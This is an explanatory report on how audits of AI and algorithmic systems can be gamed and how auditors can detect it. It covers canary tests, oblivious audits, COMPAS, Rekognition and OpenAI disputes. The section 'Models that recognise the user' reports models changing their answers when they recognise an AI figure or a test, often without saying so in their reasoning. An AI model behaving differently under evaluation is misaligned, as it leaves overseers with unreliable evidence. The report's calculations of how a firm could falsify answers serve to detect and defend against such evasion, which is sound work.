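After the study, the operator changed how it labels scores. Its May 2025 policy, issued when the site was called LMArena, explicitly allowed all developers to test several versions of a model (LMArena, 2025). If a developer tested more than ten in parallel, the released model's score would be "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. In September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the operator introduced a "preliminary" label for any model it had tested anonymously before release, regardless of the number of versions tested.

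*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena's April 2026 policy, also now requires a developer that wants a score before full release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Arena removes the model from the ranking if they turn out to differ.

The later policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several versions and see the results privately. Readers can tell from the label that a score may change, but not how many versions the developer tried or how the others scored.

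### Protections

Black and colleagues suggest that a regulator could run a firm's model on hypothetical applicants the firm has never seen, much as bank regulators test banks against secret scenarios. The firm then can't choose a flattering sample or adjust its model to fit the test. But if it can submit 20 versions and see each score, it can still find one that scores well by chance. The regulator would need to limit the number of attempts, and either replace the data regularly or rotate between several sets.

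When test data is secret, outsiders can't check whether the test is any good. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines this risk in rankings run by private organisations, such as Scale AI, that hide some or all of their evaluation process. A second auditor could inspect the data in confidence.

Before the test, the firm or the auditor can file a plan that specifies the model version, data, groups, main measure and threshold. They can still run other analyses, but must report them separately as exploratory. Black and colleagues acknowledge that such plans are less reliable when the data already exists, because the firm may have looked at the results before filing. A plan is more convincing if it covers future applicants, such as next quarter's.

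Someone other than the firm should still choose, or at least approve, the measure. Meding and Hagendorff are wary of reporting every measure because the results can contradict one another, but they note that it can expose hidden moral assumptions. One solution is to justify a single main measure and report the others in an appendix.

Black and colleagues also propose that firms record all the analyses they ran before choosing a model and dataset. The Boston lender would then have to show its average gap of 20.1 points alongside the flattering 6.7. A firm could still run some tests privately and leave them out of the record, though an auditor might catch this by checking computing logs or interviewing staff. Arena could publish the number of versions tested and their scores without relying on developers to report them, because the private tests take place on its own site.

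## Systems that answer differently under audit

Even if an auditor has settled the data, groups and measure in advance, the results may not show how the system treats ordinary users. In an announced audit, the firm usually knows when the tests will take place, which account they will come from and often what the questions are. The system may then behave differently for the auditor for any of three reasons:

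- The firm leaves the system alone but alters the answers that the auditor sees.
- The firm changes the system during the audit or after it, perhaps for reasons that have nothing to do with the auditor.
- The model itself reacts to signs of who is asking, possibly without its developer's knowledge.

If a system answers differently during an audit than in everyday use, the auditor knows that the audit result is unreliable, but not yet why. The firm may have altered the answers to mislead the auditor, or it may have updated the system in good faith.

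### Meta's ad library

Meta runs a public library where anyone can search the ads on Facebook and Instagram. In 2024, Japanese regulators were using it to look for scam ads, such as fake celebrity endorsements. A Reuters investigation, republished by Carrier Management (2025), describes internal documents about how Meta responded.

According to the documents, Meta feared that Japan would make it verify the identity of every advertiser. It estimated that verifying all advertisers would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%. Staff realised that the regulators were treating library searches as a "simple test" of how well the company dealt with scams. They worked out which search terms people in Japan used to find scam ads, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. The stated aim was to make problematic ads "not findable" for "regulators,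 investigators, and journalists". Within a few months, staff were finding fewer than 100 such ads a week, and on the last four days they found none. Japan did not impose the verification rule, and Meta went on to use the approach in other countries.

Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, told Reuters that this was not misleading. The company had removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library, he said, so fewer scams in the library meant fewer scams on the platforms. He also denied that Meta had tried to stall regulation, and said user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in the past year.

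Stone is right that each deletion removed a real ad, but Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the practice "regulatory theater". The library is a fair guide to the platforms only if Meta removes scams at the same rate whether or not a regulator is likely to search for them. Suppose a platform carries 1,000 scam ads and the regulator's usual search terms would find 100 of them. If the firm deletes only those 100, the regulator's count falls to zero while 900 scam ads remain.

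A regulator can look for this kind of selective cleaning by comparing the results for its usual search terms with those for new ones. If scams disappear for the usual terms but not for the new ones, the count for the usual terms is a poor measure of scams across the platform. Regulators can also use evidence from outside the library. Taiwan's government, for example, has built its own AI system to scan ads on Meta's platform and a portal where the public can report fraudulent ones.

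### Catching altered answers with canaries

A firm that sells a hiring or lending model could mislead an auditor more directly, by giving the auditor different answers from those its customers get. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculate how few false answers this would take. Suppose an auditor sends 400 applications, 200 from each of two groups. Each changed answer moves one group's selection rate by half a percentage point, so hiding ten points of disparity takes 20 changed answers, or 5% of the total.

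The auditor can set a trap by including *canaries*, which are questions whose true answers the auditor already knows. For example, the auditor could submit some of the applications beforehand through an ordinary customer's account. If the firm changes the answer to any of these during the audit, the auditor will notice. The chance of this is

1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

where m is the number of changed answers, n is the number of questions, k is the number of canaries, and q is the chance that the firm can't tell a canary from any other question. With 20 changed answers, five canaries and q at 80%, this gives

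1 − (1 − 0.8 × 20/400)⁵ ≈ 0.18

If the firm changed 20 answers, the auditor would catch it about 18% of the time. If it changed only two, the chance would be about 2%. For a 90% chance of catching the firm when it changed 20 answers, the auditor would need 57 canaries.

Small groups make the problem worse. If one group makes up only 10% of the 400 applicants, changing four answers is enough to hide ten points, and five canaries would detect the changes about 4% of the time. An auditor can reduce this risk by including equal numbers from each group.

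An unexpected answer to a canary application doesn't prove deceit, because the firm may have updated its system since the application was first submitted. The auditor can check by submitting the same application through the ordinary account again. If that answer hasn't changed, an update is an unlikely explanation. Auditors need to repeat the test more times with chatbots, which can give different answers to the same question by chance.

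### Hiding the audit questions

Canaries work better if the firm doesn't know which answers will count. Godinot and colleagues propose an "oblivious" audit, which has four steps:

1. The auditor and the firm agree on a long list of candidates, say 2,000 applications, that represents the people the system normally assesses.
2. The firm runs its system on the whole list and commits to the answers by sending the auditor a digital fingerprint, which would expose any later change.
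3. The auditor picks 400 of the answers at random and fetches them by *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic method for reading entries in a database without its owner learning which ones.
4. The auditor calculates the parity gap from those 400 answers and checks the canaries among them.

The firm reveals no more than it would in an ordinary audit, because the auditor sees only 400 answers. The method is also fast. In the researchers' tests, fetching an entry from a database much larger than 2,000 yes-or-no answers took about a millisecond.

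A longer list of applicants doesn't by itself make a deceptive firm easier to catch, although Godinot and colleagues argue that it would, because the firm would have to falsify many more answers. Hiding ten points across 2,000 applicants, half from each group, takes 100 changes, compared with 20 for the shorter list, but that is still 5% of the answers. A canary's chance of exposing the firm depends on the share of answers that are false, not on their number, so five canaries would still catch it about 18% of the time.

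Hiding the sample helps because the firm can't be sure what the auditor will find in it. If the firm brought the gap on the whole list down exactly to the permitted limit, it would fail about half the time, since the gap among the 400 would be above the limit about as often as below it. To pass reliably, the firm would need a safety margin. The paper's main theorem sets this at

√(2 × ln(4/δ) / n_min)

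where δ is the chance of failure that the firm accepts and n_min is the size of the smaller group in the sample. With δ at 5% and 200 people per group, the margin is about 21 points. The firm would then change about 310 answers, or 15.5% of the list, and five canaries would catch it about 48% of the time.

That figure makes the audit look harder to pass than it is. The theorem gives a number of changes that is enough for the firm to pass, not the minimum needed, although the paper presents it as a lower bound on the firm's effort. The margin comes from a deliberately cautious inequality. If the tool selects about half of all applicants, the gap in a random sample of 400 typically differs from the gap on the whole list by only about 4.5 points, so a margin of about seven points would be enough to pass 95% of the time.

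| Audit of 400 answers, with ten points to hide | False answers | Share of all answers | Chance that five canaries catch the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm knows the 400 | 20 | 5% | 18% |
| Hidden among 2,000, no margin | 100 | 5% | 18%, but the firm also fails the parity test about half the time |
| Hidden among 2,000, seven-point margin | 174 | 8.7% | 30% |
| Hidden among 2,000, the theorem's margin | 310 | 15.5% | 48% |

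Hiding the sample is still worthwhile. On the same assumptions, a firm that didn't know the questions would have at least about a one-in-three chance of failing the parity test or changing a canary, however many answers it falsified, compared with 18% when it knows them.

In their experiments, Godinot and colleagues used credit card, criminal justice and hate speech data, and assumed that a firm wanted to hide half of its parity gap. They report that the oblivious audit often roughly doubled the chance of detection. With COMPAS data and race as the protected characteristic, for example, the chance with five canaries rose from 10.7% to 20.5%. But in all seven of their comparisons, the theorem's margin was larger than the permitted gap, so no number of changes could satisfy it. For the oblivious audit, the researchers instead counted the changes needed to erase the whole gap, while for the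 ordinary audit they counted those needed to hide half of it, and this difference accounts for the doubling.

The paper describes the method as a proof of concept and acknowledges that a firm could still falsify answers across the whole list. If the list doesn't resemble the people the system actually assesses, a pass is also weak evidence of how the system treats them.

### The Facebook feed in the 2020 election

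An auditor can receive only genuine answers and still reach a misleading conclusion if the system changes during the study. Between 24 September and 23 December 2020, academics working with Meta ran an experiment on how Facebook's feed affected users during the US election. They gave randomly chosen users a feed with the newest posts first and compared it with Facebook's usual algorithmic feed. In 2023 they reported in *Science* that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed.

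In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to the feed during the experiment to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Using separate Meta data covering about a year, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by around 24% while the changes could have been in effect. The experiment therefore probably tested a stricter algorithm than the one Facebook normally used.

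Subtracting the 24% from the 40.9% doesn't give the effect of the normal algorithm, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and their study periods only partly overlap. Bagchi and colleagues also compared one period with another, so other events around the election could have influenced their figure.

Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports the replies. Meta said it had been forthcoming about the emergency measures. The study's researchers said their conclusions stood but applied to the algorithm Facebook was using at the time. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely.

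Nothing in these accounts suggests that Meta changed the feed to influence the study. The company had an obvious reason to act against false claims about the election, and although it funded the research and supplied 12 of the authors, it had no right to approve the results. But Bagchi and colleagues note that a platform could make similar changes to improve its image if it knew that researchers were studying it. Platforms don't have to register changes to their algorithms in advance, as the academics did with their research plan.

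A dated log of changes would have let readers judge how far the results applied to other periods. Jackson (2024), who worked on the congressional investigation into the attack on the US Capitol, writes in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* that a leaked memo describes only 12 of the 63 measures. Meta switched some of these off at the end of November or in early December, before the experiment ended, so the study's "usual algorithm" changed while the experiment was running.

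Without a log, an auditor can repeat a fixed set of tests throughout the study and look for sudden shifts. This would show roughly when a system changed, though not what the firm had done or why. It also requires a steady supply of data. The dataset that Bagchi and colleagues used had received no updates from Facebook since 2022.

### Changes after the audit

A firm can also replace its system after the audit. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) ask how an audit result could stay accurate even then. They call an estimate *manipulation-proof* if it is within a chosen distance of the true value for every model the firm could switch to without contradicting its audit answers.

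A random sample usually doesn't ensure that an audit's estimate will stay accurate if the firm later changes its model. In an extreme case, a tool rejects every man, and the auditor wants to estimate the share of 10,000 women it selects to within 25 percentage points. Checking about two dozen randomly chosen women is enough for a 90% chance of an estimate that accurate. But the firm could later change its decision on every woman the auditor didn't check. To rule out an error of more than 25 points however the firm changed those decisions, the auditor would have to check about 5,000 women.

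The auditor can do much better by knowing what kind of model the firm uses. Suppose a tool accepts everyone who scores above some cut-off on a test marked from 0 to 100. Once the auditor learns that the tool rejects a score of 69 and accepts 70, the auditor can work out its answer for every other score. The auditor can find that point with about seven questions by halving the range each time, and the firm can't move the cut-off later without contradicting one of the answers.

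Yan and Zhang extend this idea to more complicated models. At each step, their best method picks the question that leaves the fewest still to ask in the worst case. They prove that no method without random choices can guarantee fewer questions. They also prove that the calculation is too slow for realistic problems, even if done approximately, so they offer a faster randomised method that may need more questions. With either method, the guarantee depends on the firm having answered honestly in the audit and on somebody checking later that the system still gives the same answers.

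It also becomes much weaker for large neural networks, which are so flexible that decisions about some applicants may reveal almost nothing about the rest. In *Fairness Auditing*, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) work out how much room an audit leaves if the firm can change any decision that the auditor didn't check. They show that the firm can increase the parity gap by at least

(N − B) / s

where N is the number of decisions that would widen the gap if the firm reversed them, B is the number of decisions the auditor can check, and s is the size of the larger group.

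Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, a gap of 5 points. The firm could widen the gap by selecting the other 500 men or rejecting the 450 selected women, so N is 950. Even if the auditor checks the 400 most useful decisions, the gap could grow by (950 − 400)/1,000, or 55 points, to 60. Many auditors also want a representative sample. If the sample must contain equal numbers of men and women and show a gap within 5 points of the true one, the auditor can't concentrate on the decisions that matter most, and the possible increase rises to 73 points.

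These figures describe what an audit can't rule out, not what firms are likely to do. Few employers would want a tool that rejected nearly all women, and a firm can't freely choose which of a real model's decisions to change. When Verma, Manisha and Gujar tested ordinary models, the possible increases were well below the theoretical ones. With a simple model of the COMPAS data, checking more than about 50 people left the firm very little room for such increases.

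The analysis covers only one audit. Anyone who retested the tool with a few dozen new applicants would easily notice a 60-point gap. The results therefore support unannounced repeat tests more than they support a larger single audit.

### Models that recognise the user

AI models can also behave differently for an auditor without anyone at the firm intending it. In August 2026 the non-profit lab Transluce published a study of this by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, *User awareness in frontier models*. Many AI tools give the model information about the user. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, for instance, can give it the email address of the user's account.

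The researchers gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 identities and changed only the information about the user. The identities fell into four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields and invented members of the general public. There were four kinds of task:

- choosing what to do in an ethical dilemma, then stating how likely it was to act that way in reality
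- estimating its chance of solving a hard problem
- grading an AI assistant's answer
- responding to a request that might or might not be harmful

On average, Claude's results differed little between well-known people in AI and the general public. For the AI figures, its confidence was 1.4 percentage points lower in the dilemmas and 1.5 points lower on the hard problems, and its grades out of ten were 0.11 points lower. It refused borderline requests about equally often for both groups.

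Some individuals made a larger difference. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, the model's confidence on the dilemmas fell by 5 points. It was also 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious, and more likely to give substantive help. When the user appeared to be the linguist Emily Bender, it was 14 points more likely to treat such requests as suspicious. An auditor's identity could therefore make a model look safer or less safe than it is for other people.

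The effect also appears in models other than Claude. Of 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence when the user appeared to be Askell, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. But in a full repeat with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, different people produced the largest effects. Pilot tests with more objective questions found no clear effect, and the study mostly measured single responses to fixed prompts, not long pieces of work.

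Zhong and colleagues think the behaviour is almost certainly an accident of training, and they found no evidence that the people named had sought special treatment. None of the developers seems to have replied publicly. Anthropic has itself disclosed a related problem. According to Fortune (2025), the company wrote in its technical report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model often recognised when it was being tested.

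Auditors can't rely on a model's written reasoning to reveal that the user's identity has changed its behaviour. In the runs with Askell's identity, GLM-4.6 mentioned the user in 64% of its reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, but the newest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3%, even though their behaviour changed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

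Auditors can measure the effect by sending identical tasks under different names, as researchers did with invented résumés. They can also remove names, email addresses and other clues from the test account. Better instructions help in some cases. In the grading task, telling the model to be objective only reduced the difference, while three of four detailed marking guides eliminated it.

Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it "doesn't think that you're looking". Steinhardt objected that random samples of everyday use can't reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors probably need both everyday samples, to check whether a model behaves the same way in tests as in normal use, and specially designed tests, to look for dangers that users have not yet run into.

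### Which protections need the firm's cooperation

| Protection | What it helps to detect | Does the firm have to cooperate? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing through ordinary accounts, and repeating the tests later | Altered answers and changes to the system | Not if the product is open to the public |
| Collecting what volunteers see on their own devices | Differences between official data and real use | No |
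| Sending the same task under different identities | A model that reacts to the user | Not if the product is open to the public |
| Canaries | Altered answers | Only in answering the audit, if the auditor can get the true answers elsewhere |
| Hiding the audit questions in a longer list | Altered answers | Yes, it has to answer the whole list and run the retrieval software |
| Manipulation-proof estimation | Later changes that would invalidate the result | Usually, because the auditor has to know the type of model |
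| A dated log of changes | Changes during or after the audit | Yes |
| Random samples from the firm's records of real use | All three problems, if the records are complete | Yes |

Researchers can study a lot about a system without the firm's permission when the public uses it directly. Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization* describes a study that used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds on X, without relying on the company to run the experiment. But a firm may forbid automated testing in its terms of use, and it can close accounts it suspects belong to researchers.

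The protections that need the firm's cooperation are realistic mainly where a regulator or contract can require them. Godinot and colleagues assume that a regulator can impose their protocol on the firm. Even then, a log written by the firm may be incomplete, so the auditor should compare it with the results of outside tests.

Hiring tools are harder to test from outside than chatbots or social media because vendors sell them to employers, not to the public. An employer that uses such a tool could help an auditor by running a few invented applications through its normal account and sharing the results, without telling the vendor which applications were invented.

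## How firms explain results that contradict their own

When an auditor's result contradicts a firm's own, the firm often replies that the auditor ran the wrong test. The firm has an interest in saying so, but it may be right, because auditors sometimes choose an unsuitable measure or test a version that customers no longer use. To judge an explanation, readers need to know what evidence would support it and who could produce that evidence.

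### Six explanations and how to check them

| The firm's explanation | Evidence that would support it | Who usually has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong measure | Both sides get the same figures when they calculate the same thing, and the firm's measure suits the way people use the system | Anyone with the data can do the calculation, but the choice of measure is partly a moral one |
| Wrong settings | The fault disappears at the recommended settings, and customers use those settings | The firm and its customers |
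| Outdated version | The old version fails a test that the new one passes, and customers have switched | The firm, if it has kept the old version |
| Unrepresentative sample | The result changes with a sample of the people or requests that the system really handles | The firm or its customers |
| Wrong product | The product in question passes an equivalent test of its own | The auditor, if both products are on sale |
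| Another party's responsibility | The fault arises only when a customer or supplier ignores clear instructions | The firm and the other party, in their contracts, manuals and logs |

A firm's explanation is less credible if the firm could easily provide evidence for it but doesn't. An explanation can also be true but incomplete. In 2018, IBM reported that its face analysis service misidentified the gender of darker-skinned women 3.46% of the time in its own version of the *Gender Shades* test. Researchers who repeated the original test that year measured an error rate of 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, while the researchers had counted every answer.

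That difference in settings probably explains much of the discrepancy, but it doesn't make 3.46% the right figure for customers. Suppose software classifies 100 faces and gets 17 wrong. If it is at least 99% confident about 80 of them and gets 3 of those wrong, the firm can report an error rate of 3.75%, but the customer still has 20 faces without a usable answer.

### COMPAS

COMPAS gives defendants a score from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and matched them with later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* uses only scores given before trial, treats medium and high scores (5 or more) as "higher risk", and counts new arrests over two years.

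| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate: share of people who did not reoffend but had a higher-risk score | 45% | 23% |
| Miss rate: share of people who reoffended but had a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Precision: share of people with a higher-risk score who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on false positive and false negative rates. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, argued in a 37-page reply that precision was the right test, and that a higher-risk score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for Black and white defendants.

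Both sides had calculated their figures correctly from the same data. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why the results could differ so much. If p is the share of a group that reoffends, then

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

If two groups reoffend at different rates but have the same precision, they can't also have the same false positive rate and the same miss rate. Suppose that half of group A and a quarter of group B reoffend, and that a score has a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.4 in both groups:

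| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 250 |
| Reoffend and had a high score | 300 | 150 |
| All people with a high score | 500 | 250 |
| Had a high score but did not reoffend | 200 of 500 | 100 of 750 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 13% |

Among people who would not have reoffended, those in group A are three times as likely to get a high score as those in group B. Yet in both groups, 60% of people with high scores reoffend.

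The seller could equalise the false positive rates at 20% and keep the precision at 0.6. But the score would then miss 70% of the reoffenders in group A and only 10% of those in group B.

Chouldechova found that 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the Broward County data had reoffended, so a score with equal precision for both groups had to have some imbalance in its errors. But the gap in false positive rates did not have to be as large as it was. If both groups had had the overall precision of 61% and the overall miss rate of 37%, their false positive rates would have been about 42% and 26%, a gap of 16 points instead of 21.

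The arithmetic also can't determine which error matters more. Chouldechova writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The effect of a false positive depends on what a high score leads to. Someone may lose their freedom if judges jail people with high scores, but may benefit if a high score leads to drug treatment or help finding work.

The data can't show whether the reoffending rates are right, because they recorded arrests rather than crimes. If police were more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person for the same conduct, some of the difference between the 51% and 39% rates would reflect policing.

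A score can also treat two groups alike and still be too inaccurate to use. Given one person who reoffended and one who didn't, COMPAS gave the higher risk score to the one who reoffended about 64% of the time in ProPublica's analysis and 68% in an earlier study by Northpointe. That study cited a rule of thumb that 70% is satisfactory.

ProPublica published a point-by-point answer to Northpointe's technical objections. Northpointe had argued that combining medium and high scores inflated the false positives. ProPublica replied that when only high scores were counted, Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to be misclassified, compared with about twice as likely when medium scores were included. This refutes the claim that the choice of cut-off created the disparity, although the ratio between two rates often rises when both fall. ProPublica also cited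 Northpointe's manual, which said that supervision agencies are interested in medium scores too. It conceded that four of 10,985 records in one analysis had overlapping dates, but this did not change the results.

In one of its answers, ProPublica wrongly argued that a white defendant with a higher-risk score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. Its own table shows that 59% of white defendants with higher-risk scores reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants. ProPublica had relied on likelihood ratios, which measure how much a higher-risk score should raise the estimate of a defendant's risk. When precision is equal across groups but reoffending rates differ, these ratios must also differ, so they are not independent evidence of bias.

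Outsiders found other problems because ProPublica had published its data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reported an important error in the two-year data. ProPublica should have excluded everyone with less than two years of follow-up, but it kept some who had reoffended. This inflated the reoffending rates and the precision but did not affect the false positive rates, which depend only on people who did not reoffend.

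Outsiders could not check Northpointe's formula directly. According to ProPublica, the company shared the basics, such as the use of education and employment, but said that the specific calculations were proprietary. ProPublica estimated that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher-risk score, after adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and later offences. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* tried to infer parts of the formula from public data, and disputed some of ProPublica's claims about it. Its analysis suggested that the score depended on age in a more complicated way than others had assumed, and not necessarily on race. It also suggested that officials may often miscalculate the scores.

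Keeping the COMPAS formula secret gave Northpointe an advantage in later disputes. When a 2018 article in *Science Advances* described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, equivant, as Northpointe is now called, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of these were not used to predict reoffending. That may well be true, but the company could have prevented the mistake by publishing the formula.

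Meding and Hagendorff call the case arguably the most famous example of fairness hacking, though they acknowledge they can't say that either side did it intentionally. The label fits poorly because there is no evidence that either side tried many measures and picked the most convenient one.

### Amazon's Rekognition

The dispute over Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition and analysis service, concerned settings and products more than measures. In July 2018, the ACLU compared photos of all 535 members of the US Congress with 25,000 police mugshots, and Rekognition wrongly matched 28 of the members. The ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80%, so the software reported any match with a confidence score of at least 80%. Amazon replied that the threshold should have been 99%, according to BGR's *Amazon's Response To Its Mugshot AI Labeling Congressmen As Criminals* (2018).

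Amazon's advice on confidence thresholds had been inconsistent. *About-Face*, a timeline by the Project On Government Oversight, notes that an earlier Amazon blog post had used an 85% threshold in an example of how police could identify people. On the day it answered the ACLU, the company recommended at least 95% in one statement and 99% in another.

In January 2019, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini published a test of a different Rekognition feature, which predicts a person's gender from a photo. It misclassified darker-skinned women as men 31% of the time and made no errors on lighter-skinned men. Matt Wood, who ran AI at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, set out the company's objections in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*.

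A firm may say that an audit tested the wrong product. Wood wrote that face analysis, which guesses attributes such as gender, is completely different from face recognition, which matches faces. He was right that 31% was not the rate at which police would misidentify women. But dozens of AI researchers signed an open letter disputing that the technologies were so separate. According to VentureBeat, they argued that developers can use the same data to train both, so bias in one is a reason to worry about the other. Buolamwini added that police can use gender to narrow a search. In testimony to Congress, she cited a report that IBM had given New York police tools to search video by skin tone and hair colour (Buolamwini, 2019, *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*).

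Testing Rekognition's face matching on the same groups was the direct way to settle this. Later in 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face recognition algorithms. Many of them falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. This supported the researchers' general concern, but NIST did not test Rekognition. Wood had written that it couldn't be downloaded for testing outside Amazon's cloud.

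Wood questioned the researchers' settings, saying that they had not disclosed their confidence threshold and that police should use 99%. His advice to police was about matching suspects, not guessing gender, so it had little bearing on the 31% error rate. In Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*, Buolamwini points out that software can be confident and wrong, and cites NIST research showing that users often keep the default settings.

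Amazon objected that the researchers had tested an outdated version of its face analysis software. They ran their test in August 2018, and Amazon released a major update in November. The objection was reasonable, since repeat tests of other companies' face analysis found that new versions can be much better. Buolamwini replied that some customers keep using old versions, and asked how many had switched. Amazon could have answered that question and run the same kind of photos through both versions.

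**Unrepresentative sample.** Amazon ran its own test on 12,000 photos, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy between groups. A gap of 31 points, like the one the audit found, would have been obvious in a sample that large. Either the new version was far better, the photos were easier, or Amazon left out answers with low confidence. Buolamwini objected that Amazon had disclosed too little about the photos for anyone to tell which.

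Wood also reported that photos of politicians produced no false matches against a million other faces at the 99% threshold. He gave no figure for the genuine matches that this threshold would miss. A higher threshold usually produces fewer false matches but more misses, so a customer needs both figures.

### How the police used it

Amazon's argument about settings depended on which settings its customers used. A spokesperson for the Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon, the only police customer Amazon had acknowledged, told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilise a confidence threshold." The system showed investigators the five closest faces, however poor the matches were. According to POGO, Amazon had worked with the office to develop the system.

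The sheriff's office worked this way because it treated the results as leads, and its policy barred investigators from taking enforcement action on a match alone. One of its slides showed a correct match with a confidence of 96.03%, which a 99% threshold would have hidden. Human review reduces the danger of a false match, but an innocent person could still come under investigation because the software listed them among its top five matches.

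When Gizmodo's report appeared, an Amazon spokesperson defended the office, saying that ignoring the 99% recommendation was not an irresponsible use of the product. In another statement, quoted by Biometric Update, Amazon said that the public had not complained about the office's use of Rekognition in two years. But people whom the software had wrongly suggested as suspects might never have known it. Amazon then published guidelines that again recommended 99% for identifying people.

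Amazon could still have argued that the customer was responsible, but not that the ACLU's settings were unrealistically loose, because the ACLU had used a threshold and the customer had not. Amazon needed evidence of the thresholds its customers used to support its objection, but it declined to tell Gizmodo whether it tracked them.

Amazon also restricted the product directly. In June 2020 it imposed a moratorium on police use of Rekognition's face comparison in criminal investigations, and it later told Computer Weekly that it had not relaxed the moratorium. Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition* covers a former employee's UK lawsuit alleging that Amazon broke it.

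### Two replies from OpenAI

AI developers now give similar explanations for results about chatbots. In October 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 had given harmful answers to 63 of 120 prompts, compared with 52 for the older GPT-4o. According to Futurism, OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect improvements made in early October. The company also said that the researchers had used the API, the interface for developers building on its models, rather than the ChatGPT app, which has more safeguards.

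The first objection has some support. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update on 3 October, made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI reports that the update cut responses that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65% to 80%. But the company used its own measure, so the figure can't be applied directly to CCDH's 63 answers. Repeating the 120 prompts on both versions would have shown how much the update helped. CCDH could test the new version, but only OpenAI could be sure of still having the old one.

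The second objection narrows the finding but doesn't refute it. Many people use GPT-5 through other companies' products, which depend on the API and may not add ChatGPT's safeguards. Anyone can enter the same prompts in the app to check whether it does better.

CCDH's comparison of the two models has a weakness that neither objection addresses. If the answers are treated as independent, chance alone would produce a difference of 11 or more harmful answers about 15% of the time. The study is therefore better evidence that GPT-5 often gave harmful answers than that it gave them more often than GPT-4o.

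Another discrepancy had so many possible causes that outsiders couldn't separate them. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model could solve more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark. The following April, Epoch AI, the research institute behind the benchmark, tested the public version of o3 and measured about 10%, according to Gülen (2025). OpenAI had partly disclosed the difference. Its research chief, Mark Chen, had said that the higher score used "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model had a lot of computing power for each problem. The December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch's.

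An article republished by BusinessGhana lists further differences. Epoch said OpenAI might have used better supporting software and might have tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said the public version was a different model, tuned for chat and products.

The public model solved 10% of 290 problems, or 29. If the larger set contained all 180 earlier problems, the model solved at most 29 of those, or 16%. In that case, the change of problems couldn't explain the whole discrepancy, and the model, the computing power or the software must have mattered too. Only OpenAI had the earlier model. It also had an advantage with the problems, because it had funded the benchmark and, according to Our World in Data, had exclusive access to some of them.

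### Responses that avoid the finding

Some firms respond by making further research harder, whether or not they dispute the result. In August 2021, Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers who ran Ad Observer, a browser extension that volunteers used to share the political ads they saw. The company said that the researchers were collecting data without permission and that its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required it to protect users' privacy.

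Both reasons could be checked. Samuel Levine, then a senior FTC official, wrote to Facebook that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and said it did not collect personal posts or information about users' friends. Facebook's terms did forbid automated collection, but the company could have made an exception.

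That month, the Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch announced that it had ended a similar study of Instagram. It said Facebook had threatened "more formal engagement" if the study continued, which AlgorithmWatch took to mean legal action. Facebook denied threatening to sue. A small organisation that can't afford a lawsuit may stop its research even if it thinks it would win.

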